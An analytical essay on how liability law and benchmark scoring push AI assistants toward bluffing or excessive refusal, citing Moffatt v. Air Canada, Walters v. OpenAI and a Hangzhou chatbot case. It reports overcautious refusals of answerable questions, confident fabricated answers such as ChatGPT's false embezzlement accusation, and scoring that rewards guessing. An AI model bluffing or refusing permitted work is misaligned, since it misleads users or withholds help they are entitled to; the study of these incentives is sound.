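# Do Liability Rules Push AI Assistants Toward Bluffing or Toward Excessive Refusal?

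## What counts as bluffing, abstaining and refusing, and who can be sued

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. It usually runs a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that the false statements read just like the true ones. When the model lacks good grounds for an answer, the assistant can guess anyway, admit that it does not know, or decline to answer. Any of these can leave somebody worse off, and the legal consequences of each depend on which body of law applies. The companies that supply assistants can adjust how often the assistants answer, so these consequences may affect whether users get confident guesses, admissions of ignorance or refusals.

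### One question, four replies

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's assistant whether she can claim a bereavement discount after she has flown, and the airline's rule is that she must apply before the flight. (The dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian ruling, began in much the same way.) The assistant might correctly tell her the rule. It might wrongly tell her that she has ninety days after the flight to apply. It might reply that it does not know but that the refunds desk will. Or it might reply that it cannot discuss refunds, although the rule is in the documents available to it.

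Bluffing means answering confidently when the system's own evidence does not support the answer. The ninety-day reply is a bluff if nothing in the system's material supports it. If the airline had left an outdated page online and the assistant repeated it faithfully, the passenger would get a wrong answer, but the assistant would not be bluffing. A wild guess that happens to match the rule is still a bluff, though nobody will sue over it. Courts therefore see only the bluffs that turn out to be wrong, mixed in with honest errors.

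"I don't know" is an abstention when the assistant lacks the answer and tells the user so. The reply about not discussing refunds is an excessive refusal because it withholds an answer that the assistant could have given reliably and that would have helped the passenger. Many refusals are not excessive, such as a refusal to explain how to poison someone. The passenger may lose the same amount of money whether she gets a false answer or no answer. If she relies on the ninety days and misses the discount, she suffers a commission harm, which is caused by what the assistant told her. If she learns nothing and flies without applying, she suffers an omission harm, which is caused by what the assistant left out.

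Three quantities describe how an assistant behaves over many questions. Its answer rate is the share of questions to which it gives a substantive answer. Its answer threshold is the lowest probability of being right at which the company lets it answer. With a threshold of 80 per cent, an assistant abstains if it gives its best answer a 60 per cent chance of being right. How well a threshold works depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated system assigns 80 per cent confidence to a set of answers, about four in five of them are right.

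Abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing by policy both lower the answer rate, but they affect the accuracy of the remaining answers differently. In an invented example, a system faces 100 questions. It is right 95 per cent of the time on 80 of them and 40 per cent of the time on the other 20. If it answers everything, it gets 84 right. If it abstains on the 20 weak ones, it gets 76 of 80 right, or 95 per cent. Now suppose the company instead bans a subject that accounts for 20 questions with the same mix of strong and weak. The answer rate is again 80 per cent, but only about 67 of the 80 answers are right. Each answer is as likely to be wrong as before the ban, and the user gets 20 fewer answers.

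In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 responses from an assistant that never, seldom or often refused. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations (plausible but false answers), and least with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate. They also did not rate a refusing assistant's answers as more accurate than those of one that never refused. These results are discouraging for a company thinking of marketing an assistant that admits when it doesn't know. But the researchers had scripted the refusals, and the refusing assistants also gave hallucinations, so participants had little reason to take a refusal as a sign of care. Some participants also saw a reason for each refusal, either too little information or conflicting information. Giving a reason raised satisfaction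 when refusals were rare but had no effect on it when they were frequent.

An assistant can also be too cautious. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77 per cent of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals may have been sound, since the model might have answered those questions incorrectly. Still, a low error rate alone does not show that an assistant is useful.

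### How a company sets the answer rate

A vendor here means any company that supplies an assistant to users. It may be a developer, which trains the model, or a deployer, which offers an assistant to its own customers, as the airline does. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. Vendors together have seven main controls.

| Control | How it works | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | The developer scores practice answers and adjusts the model towards the high scorers | Single questions, in every subject |
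| System instructions | The model receives standing text before each conversation | Single questions or whole subjects, depending on the wording |
| Output filters | A separate check blocks or rewrites a draft reply | Usually single replies |
| Retrieval | The system looks up documents and answers from them | Single questions |
| Topic bans | The assistant turns away anything in a listed field | Whole subjects |
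| Regional blocking | The vendor switches off a function in one place | Whole subjects or functions, for everyone there |
| Warnings | A notice tells users that output may be wrong | No direct effect on the answer rate |

Training is the deepest of these, and ordinary scoring tends to reward guessing because an unanswered question earns no points. Nahar and colleagues describe R-Tuning, which instead trains a model to answer where it is confident and decline where it is not. Retrieval gives the system documents to work from, which are more reliable than its memory, and a stricter version only quotes them. Most warnings are blanket warnings, which are the same for every answer. The same warning would appear beside both the ninety-day reply and the correct one, so it doesn't help the passenger tell them apart.

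A topic ban is much easier to build, and to explain to a lawyer, than question-by-question abstention, because the system only has to recognise the topic, not produce a usable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Regional blocking is cruder still, but vendors can evidently apply it quickly. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI's assistant had already changed in Minnesota before a federal judge refused, in September 2026, to suspend the state's new law. That law concerns sexualised images, not answers to questions, so the case shows only that a vendor can and will vary an assistant by state.

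### From the developer to the injured person

Several parties can be involved when an assistant's answer causes harm. The developer trains the model, a deployer builds a service on it, and a professional user, such as a lawyer or a doctor, may use the output in work for a client. The injured person is sometimes the user. *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, from the legal news service Law360, reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, saying that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. But the injured person may also be someone who never used the assistant. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responds that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable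 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The developer can blame the deployer's instructions, the deployer can blame the model, and both can blame the professional who failed to check the output. Only the developer sets the training rewards. A deployer such as an airline can write instructions, choose documents and ban topics, while the professional's main safeguard is to verify the output before using it. In theory, then, a rule that makes deployers pay will produce topic bans sooner than better-calibrated models, unless deployers can recover the money from developers by contract.

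### What a claimant or an authority must show

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that US law imposes a general duty for harm to people and property, but a more limited one for emotional or reputational harm. They add that courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, and that causation is harder to prove when a chain of several companies is involved.

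Under strict liability, taking care is not a defence. The claimant must prove the harm, its cause and whatever brings the case within the rule, such as a defect in a product. American product liability mixes strict and fault-based tests and differs from state to state. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. That may be changing. According to the National Law Review, a Florida federal court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a minor's dealings with a companion chatbot, treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint was about specific design features. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its own filings.

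Consumer protection law concerns what a company led its customers to believe. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices, but it need not prove intent to deceive. Private claimants generally have to show a loss of their own, and they often bring these claims alongside others. For example, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the first ten ChatGPT suits California agreed to coordinate in March 2026 include claims under both product liability law and the state's unfair competition law.

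Professional sanctions don't require an injured claimant, and they fall on the professional rather than the AI vendor. A US federal court can penalise a lawyer who signs a filing without making a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind it, as a New York court did in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) after lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Licensing laws reserve certain work, such as practising law or medicine, for licence holders. The authority must show that the defendant did reserved work without a licence, and the accuracy of the work usually doesn't matter. Private claimants have begun to make similar arguments. Law360 reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug.

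A legislature can soften any of these regimes with a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. An immunity goes further because it protects even a company that took no care.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is the most important immunity for American internet companies. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a service that helps to create a statement can lose its protection for that statement.

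The case against covering chatbots follows from that wording. The chatbot composes the sentence, so the information comes from the vendor's own system, not from "another" provider. *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, from GZERO Media, notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing. The case for covering them is that everything in the output derives from other people's text or the user's prompt, so the chatbot only remixes third-party material. *Defamation by chatbot*, in the Daily Journal, argues that this defence should fail whenever the claimant can prove that the falsehood existed nowhere before the chatbot published it.

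That reply is strongest against bluffs, because an invented ninety-day window has no earlier author for the vendor to blame. It is much weaker against an assistant that accurately quotes a mistaken web page. Henderson and colleagues therefore argue that immunity depends on technical design, and they analyse quote-only systems separately from models that write freely. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), similarly advises clients that the defence is stronger the closer a tool stays to organising what users wrote. In theory this gives vendors a reason to quote more and compose less. It gives them much less reason to abstain, since immunity for quotations would protect them even when the quoted page is wrong.

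In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described whether Section 230 applies to newly generated output as an issue of first impression. The nearest rulings concern advertisements. On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in California decided two suits against Meta over fraudulent share promotions on Facebook, both covered in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. In *Bouck*, the claimants alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and images, and the judge refused Meta Section 230 immunity at that stage. In *Suddeth*, the claimants alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements, and the judge upheld the immunity. The pair is close to a controlled comparison, but *Bouck* rests on untested allegations. In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* because the claim that Meta's own false statements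 had induced people to buy shares was in substance a securities claim, which federal law barred the claimants from bringing under state law.

Section 230 has hardly come up in suits about chatbots. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), observes that courts have handled these cases under product liability, negligence and defamation without needing the statute. Character.AI did not raise it in the litigation against it, according to an interview in Fortune (2025). Google seems not to have relied on it either when the activist Robby Starbuck sued in Delaware over fabricated accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) let the suit go ahead in July after rejecting Google's arguments about damages, publication and malice, and the opinion never mentions Section 230. Companies usually raise a defence they expect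 to win, so its absence suggests that their lawyers consider it weak. However, their decision not to raise it binds no court, and another vendor could still do so.

Even a vendor that did so might gain less than it would have a year earlier. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A chatbot vendor that is denied that protection early in a California federal court must now settle or pay for the rest of the case before it can appeal the denial.

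## How expected costs set the answer threshold

A vendor without immunity may have to pay for some of its assistant's wrong answers. Whether this liability makes the assistant more careful or just less useful depends on the size of the damages, what the vendor earns from a right answer, and what it loses when the assistant gives no answer.

### The vendor's rule

Suppose the assistant's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. A right answer earns the vendor b, perhaps in fees or in a customer who comes back. A wrong one costs it w, which covers damages and legal fees as well as lost goodwill. Not answering costs it a, since a user who gets nothing may go elsewhere. On average, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)w to the vendor, while not answering is worth −a. Answering is therefore at least as good as silence when

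p ≥ (w − a)/(b + w).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. If a wrong answer costs the vendor more than silence, increasing w raises the threshold, and increasing either a or b lowers it. If a wrong answer costs less than silence, the threshold is negative and the vendor does best by answering every question, however weak the evidence.

The socially best threshold has the same form, but b counts the benefit to everyone, including the user, and w counts all the harm, whoever bears it. If the vendor's threshold is lower than the socially best one, the assistant bluffs on questions that fall between the two. If it is higher, the assistant refuses questions it should have answered. Most liability rules change w, although liability for withholding an answer would raise a.

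The formula treats every answer as confident. A real assistant can also hedge, which lowers w if users then rely on the answer less. Tying damages to stated confidence would give vendors a reason to have their assistants hedge honestly.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a right answer is worth 1 unit to society, a wrong answer does 4 units of harm, and declining to answer does 0.2. Society's threshold is then (4 − 0.2)/(1 + 4), or 0.76. The vendor earns only 0.3 from a right answer, because users keep most of the value, and it loses 0.2 when the assistant declines. Its loss from a wrong answer, w, is 0.1 in goodwill plus the share q of the harm that it pays for, so w = 0.1 + 4q.

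| Share of harm the vendor pays (q) | Vendor's cost of a wrong answer (w) | Vendor's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Below zero | Answers everything |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Bluffs between 0.375 and 0.76 |
| About 0.42 | 1.78 | 0.76 | Matches society's threshold |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.886 | Refuses too much between 0.76 and 0.886 |

As liability covers a larger share of the harm, the answer threshold rises steeply at first and then flattens. Liability for a tenth of the harm is enough to stop the guesses least likely to be right, but the assistant will still answer a question when it has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Society loses 1.0 on average from such an answer, compared with 0.2 if the assistant declines to answer.

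The vendor in the last row pays for all the harm but earns less than a third of the benefit, so its incentives still differ from society's. Suppose the assistant has an 85 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. Answering is worth 0.25 to society, while silence is worth −0.2. But answering is worth −0.36 to the vendor, so the assistant says nothing. If the vendor earned the full benefit of 1, its threshold would be 0.765, almost the same as society's.

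The 42 per cent figure depends on how much the vendor earns from each right answer. A vendor that earned 0.6 would match society's threshold at a share of about 66 per cent. The vendor of an expensive research tool for lawyers can therefore bear more liability than the vendor of a free assistant before its product becomes too cautious. A court is unlikely to know how much of the benefit either vendor captures.

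In practice q is often well below 1. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) applies the economics of accident law to chatbots and gives several reasons. People are less likely to sue when the harm is spread thinly, slow to appear or hard to trace to one company. By the time they sue, the model may have changed, which makes its earlier behaviour hard to prove. Some companies also cannot pay damages. All of this pushes towards bluffing. Legal error can push the other way, because a company that expects courts to make mistakes may overinvest in precautions to look clearly careful. For an assistant, refusing is probably the cheapest precaution that a court can easily see.

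### Marking schemes that reward guessing

Developers face a similar formula long before any lawsuit, because the tests on which they compare models have marking schemes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that these schemes help to explain why models still guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". So b is 1, w and a are both 0, and the threshold is 0. A model that wants the best score should always guess. (Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this kind of marking. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.)

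Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error and to state this penalty in the question. If w is t/(1 − t), b is 1 and a is 0, the threshold is exactly t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the threshold rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

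Damages also penalize errors, with the advantage that they can reflect real-world harm. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might do this, but they consider it impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A court that awards damages measures that harm case by case, but only for people who sue and win, and usually long after the developer has trained the model.

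*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and did not answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses just a tenth of a point.

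They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. The model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. With Grok 4, wrong answers fell from about 47 to 15 per cent, but right answers also fell, from 49 to 36 per cent. A developer that advertises accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the safeguard out, but one that had to pay for errors might well include it, since it removed more than two wrong answers for each right one it lost.

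### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A vendor that wants a higher threshold still has to get the model to apply it. In the same experiments, Kalai and colleagues offered the four models partial credit for abstaining and stated the amount in the question. Credit of 75 per cent should have the same effect on the decision as a penalty of 3 points per error, and credit of 90 per cent the same effect as a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but at both of these levels all four would have scored higher by never answering.

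Smaller models did worse. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. Even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was right, they barely took the threshold into account. Commercial models are much stronger, so these results don't carry over to them directly, but the results do show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence that an assistant refuses the right questions.

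According to Moon, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention barely changed with the stated penalty, and that comparing the model's stated confidence with a threshold afterwards gave better results. An earlier attempt to train models to follow thresholds in the prompt failed, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that succeeds. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the scoring rule to commercial retrieval products. It deducts 4 points per error, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80 per cent. It does not tell the providers about the penalty, so it tests the caution they have already built in.

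A deployer that cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of instructions on questions about obscure facts. The simpler set told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. The other asked for the model's confidence, gave it honesty principles, and announced payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. These payoffs imply an answer threshold of 0.7.

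| GPT-5 mini | Answer rate | Answers that were wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| "Say I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 19% |

The simple instruction produced the lowest error rate, but it also suppressed more than half of the answers the model would have got right. With an older and smaller Llama model, the instruction cut the answer rate to 0.2 per cent. A deployer that has received a lawyer's letter will probably try the simple instruction first, and if it looks only at the error rate, it will conclude that the change worked. Zong and colleagues found that the announced payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect on selective answering.

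### What a refusal costs the vendor

There is little direct evidence on the value of a in the formula, but the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which people preferred false answers to refusals, gives some idea of its size. They divided their American participants into five groups, and each participant saw 18 replies. One group saw no refusals, while the other four saw either two or four, with or without a reason for refusing. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply on a scale from 1 to 5.

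Refusals scored about 1.9 points lower than the average for correct and false answers. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Refusals with a reason still scored only 1.91 when there were two refusals and 1.41 when there were four.

Correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. Together, these gaps imply that a false answer earned roughly 1.5 points more than a refusal. A vendor that cared only about these ratings would never let its assistant abstain, even when the answer was almost certainly wrong. The same is true in the first row of the invented example, where abstaining is worse for the vendor than an error. Developers also use human preferences in training, so they may unintentionally build this bias into the model.

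But the participants' overall opinion of the assistant did not differ significantly between the five groups. That measure combined 13 items, including trust, usefulness and willingness to use the system again. It is arguably closer to what brings in revenue, and the lack of a significant difference suggests that a few refusals cost a vendor very little. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that sometimes did.

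*a* could be large or close to zero, depending on whether the vendor loses money when a single reply disappoints a user or only when a user leaves. The experiment can't show which, because participants saw 18 prepared replies to general questions, had no rival assistant to switch to and suffered no consequences from false answers. Someone who misses a refund because of a false answer might come to prefer refusals.

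### Uncertain confidence and whole-topic refusals

A vendor can choose the right threshold and still get an assistant that bluffs, because the model may be overconfident. Suppose the threshold is 0.76, but answers to which the model assigns a confidence of 0.80 are right only 60 per cent of the time. The assistant will still give those answers. The vendor can compensate by raising the threshold, provided that the model gives correct answers higher confidence scores than incorrect ones. If it doesn't, a higher threshold removes correct and incorrect answers alike.

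Even a corrected confidence score may not work in a new setting. Moon adjusted models' confidence scores on one set of questions, then used the adjusted scores to decide which questions to answer in another set. At a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than giving the models the option of saying "I abstain". An airline therefore can't assume that a developer's general calibration figures hold for questions about refunds.

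Many vendors avoid the problem by refusing whole topics, which makes liability much more damaging. The assistant described earlier faced 100 questions and was right 95 per cent of the time on 80 of them and 40 per cent of the time on the other 20. With society's values from the invented example, abstaining on only the 20 weak questions gives a total value of 56, answering everything gives 20, and refusing the whole topic gives −20.

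If the vendor has to pay for all the harm, its threshold is 0.886. If it can judge each question separately, it answers the 80 strong ones and abstains on the 20 weak ones, which is the best outcome for society. If it can only allow or ban the whole topic, it has to go by its average accuracy of 84 per cent. Because that is below the threshold, it bans the topic, which is the worst outcome. How much excessive refusal a liability rule causes therefore depends heavily on how well vendors can tell their good answers from their bad ones.

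### Accuracy, price and withdrawal

So far p has been fixed, but a vendor can also spend money to raise it. Liability increases the incentive to do so, but unevenly across questions. In the 100-question example, raising accuracy on the 80 strong questions from 95 to 99 per cent would be worth about 1.3 to the vendor with no liability and about 14 with full liability. Raising accuracy on the 20 weak questions from 40 to 95 per cent would be worth 4.4 with no liability and only 5.6 with full liability, although society would gain 19. The vendor gains so little under full liability because it can instead decline to answer the weak questions, at a cost of just 4. Heavy liability may therefore do little to improve accuracy on the subjects where assistants are worst.

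Liability also affects whether a vendor offers the assistant at all. A fully liable vendor that answers only the 80 strong questions makes 2.4 from a service worth 56 to society. If running the service costs more than 2.4, the vendor will close it or raise its price. Sarel warns that producers add the expected cost of lawsuits to their prices, and that this cost may drive out small companies and leave only wealthy ones. A higher price would raise b and so lower the threshold, but only if users will pay more for a more reliable assistant. The refusal experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will.

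Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) makes a distinction that is standard in economics, between how carefully someone does an activity and how much of it they do. Under negligence, a company that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit the activity. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so it considers both how careful to be and how much of the activity to do.

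Sarel applies this to an AI company with two examples. In the first, an extra hour of checking costs $100 and reduces the chance of a $20,000 harm from 10 to 9 per cent. This saves $200 in expected harm, so the company does the check under either negligence or strict liability. In the second, the company decides whether to launch one program, which brings in $2,500, or two, which together bring in $3,500. Each program causes $2,000 of expected harm and needs $100 of precautions, so launching one leaves society $400 better off and launching two leaves it $700 worse off. Under negligence the company launches both, because it pays only for the precautions. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm, so it launches only one.

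The argument assumes that courts look at how carefully a company acts but not at how often. Sarel notes that the legal scholar Stephen Gilles disputes this, and that other scholars argue negligence rules can also lead to too little activity.

The line between care and activity is unusually hard to draw for an AI assistant, because a court could treat the decision whether to answer a question as either one. If the court treats it as activity, a vendor that has built and tested its assistant properly pays nothing for a wrong answer, so its q is 0 and it has no financial reason to let the assistant abstain. If the court treats it as part of due care, the court has to specify how confident the assistant should have been.

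## Negligence: what reasonable care asks of a chatbot

Judges who treat the decision to answer as part of due care can assess it with an established test. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). Sarel's extra hour of checking costs $100 and saves $200 in expected harm, so skipping it would be careless under this test.

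### Abstaining as a precaution

Most precautions cost the company money. Abstaining mainly costs the users, who lose the answers that would have been right. In the invented example, a right answer is worth 1 unit to society, a wrong answer does 4 units of harm and declining does 0.2. Hand's comparison then looks like this:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected harm from answering | Cost of abstaining | What care requires |
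|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.8 | Abstain |
| 76% | 0.96 | 0.96 | Either |
| 85% | 0.6 | 1.05 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.2 | 1.15 | Answer |

The two costs are equal when the chance of being right is 76 per cent, which is society's threshold. If courts applied the test perfectly, a vendor would pay only for wrong answers given below that threshold, so it would do best to abstain below it and answer above it. With an 85 per cent chance of being right, a vendor would therefore answer under negligence, whereas the vendor that had to pay for every error kept silent.

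In theory, negligence also works better when enforcement is patchy. A vendor liable for every error matched society's threshold for answering only if it paid for about 42 per cent of the harm. Under a perfect negligence rule, any share from 42 per cent upwards produces this match, because the vendor can avoid paying by abstaining when it should.

A judge sees a single answer, knows that it was wrong, and has to work out how likely it was to be right beforehand. Judging a whole safeguard is easier. With Grok 4, the answer-twice check that Kalai and colleagues tested removed about 32 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about 13 right ones. At the invented values, that prevents 128 units of harm but loses about 22 units of benefit and requires extra computing. A claimant could present such figures without knowing how confident the model was in the answer that injured her, though she would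 still have to show that the safeguard would probably have caught that answer.

### An airline and its own refund rule

Nobody seems to have attempted this calculation in the best-known rulings so far. The earliest is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the reduced fare well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading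 words".

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

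Rivers dealt with carelessness in one short paragraph. Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which interest and fees brought to $812.02. (The decision contains two errors of addition, which together made the award $20 too low.)

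Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no precautions to weigh. It is also impossible to tell whether the reply was a bluff. The chatbot gave it in the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so an employee may have scripted it. The result still fits Hand's test reasonably well, because the airline had the correct rule on its own website and making the chatbot agree with it would have cost little.

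A lawyer reading this decision would tell Air Canada that linking to the source isn't enough, since the chatbot had already done that. The lawyer would suggest having the chatbot quote the page, or send passengers there without stating the rule itself. Banning the topic of refunds would be just as safe, because this tort requires a statement, and it would be simpler. Honest abstention therefore has no legal advantage over excessive refusal. A warning might make reliance less reasonable, but the airline would then have to explain why it offers customers a tool they shouldn't trust. The lawyer would also suggest submitting the contract in any future case, because Air Canada relied on terms it never showed the tribunal.

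In a message to a mailing list for academic lawyers, Hedley (2024) described the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial. That seems fair, since the tribunal's paragraph on carelessness might have been very different if the defendant had been well prepared.

### A false accusation and a doubtful reader

OpenAI was much better prepared in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the excerpts he pasted in, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Riehl then gave it a link to the complaint. A commentary from the think tank AEI quotes the court's finding that ChatGPT warned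 him it could not open the link or reach the internet, and had no information from the period in question. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes a series of unsuccessful attempts before ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary. The summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement.

ChatGPT at first correctly declined to answer, then bluffed when the user persisted. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

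One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had received its warnings and knew that the lawsuit was too recent to be in the model's training data. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Another ground was that Walters had suffered no actual damage, as he conceded under questioning.

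The remaining ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading". He argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent in itself. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error no matter how careful it had been. She found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, citing both its work on reducing errors and its "robust and recurrent warnings". Walters also failed to show actual malice, which he had to do because he was a public figure. Actual malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

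ChatGPT's early refusals helped OpenAI, but only because they made Riehl less likely to believe the later answer. On that reasoning, an assistant that declines twice and then gives in gets the same credit as one that would have kept declining. Continuing to decline would have made ChatGPT almost no less useful, since a model cannot usefully summarize a document it cannot read. Walters presented no evidence about precautions, so Cason never had to consider this precaution.

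After this ruling, OpenAI's lawyers would have had little reason to recommend anything beyond continuing to display the warnings, keeping records of its work on errors and having its expert available to testify again. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but he observes that if disclaimers alone defeat defamation claims, there will be no more suits of this sort to bring. The ruling's ground about the reader would defeat fewer claims. A landlord who has never caught an assistant inventing anything may well believe a false claim it makes about a prospective tenant, who could then lose the flat without ever having seen a warning.

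### The wrong campus

The Hangzhou Internet Court heard a case about a chatbot that repeated an error after the user corrected it. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him incorrect information about a campus. When he corrected it, its reply still stated that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan if that was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, its reply acknowledged the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

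The court held that the promise did not bind the company. Software is not a legal person, the company had not used it to convey the promise, and Liang could not reasonably rely on a commitment that a model had generated at random. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, but Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's refund rule on the airline's own website.

The court also decided that the chatbot was a service, which made the company liable only for fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose against which to inspect its quality, that its answers are not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot adequately foresee or control them. It added that strict liability might hold back the industry. One of the court's judges later wrote of a possible "chilling effect" on innovation, but did not discuss assistants that refuse too many questions.

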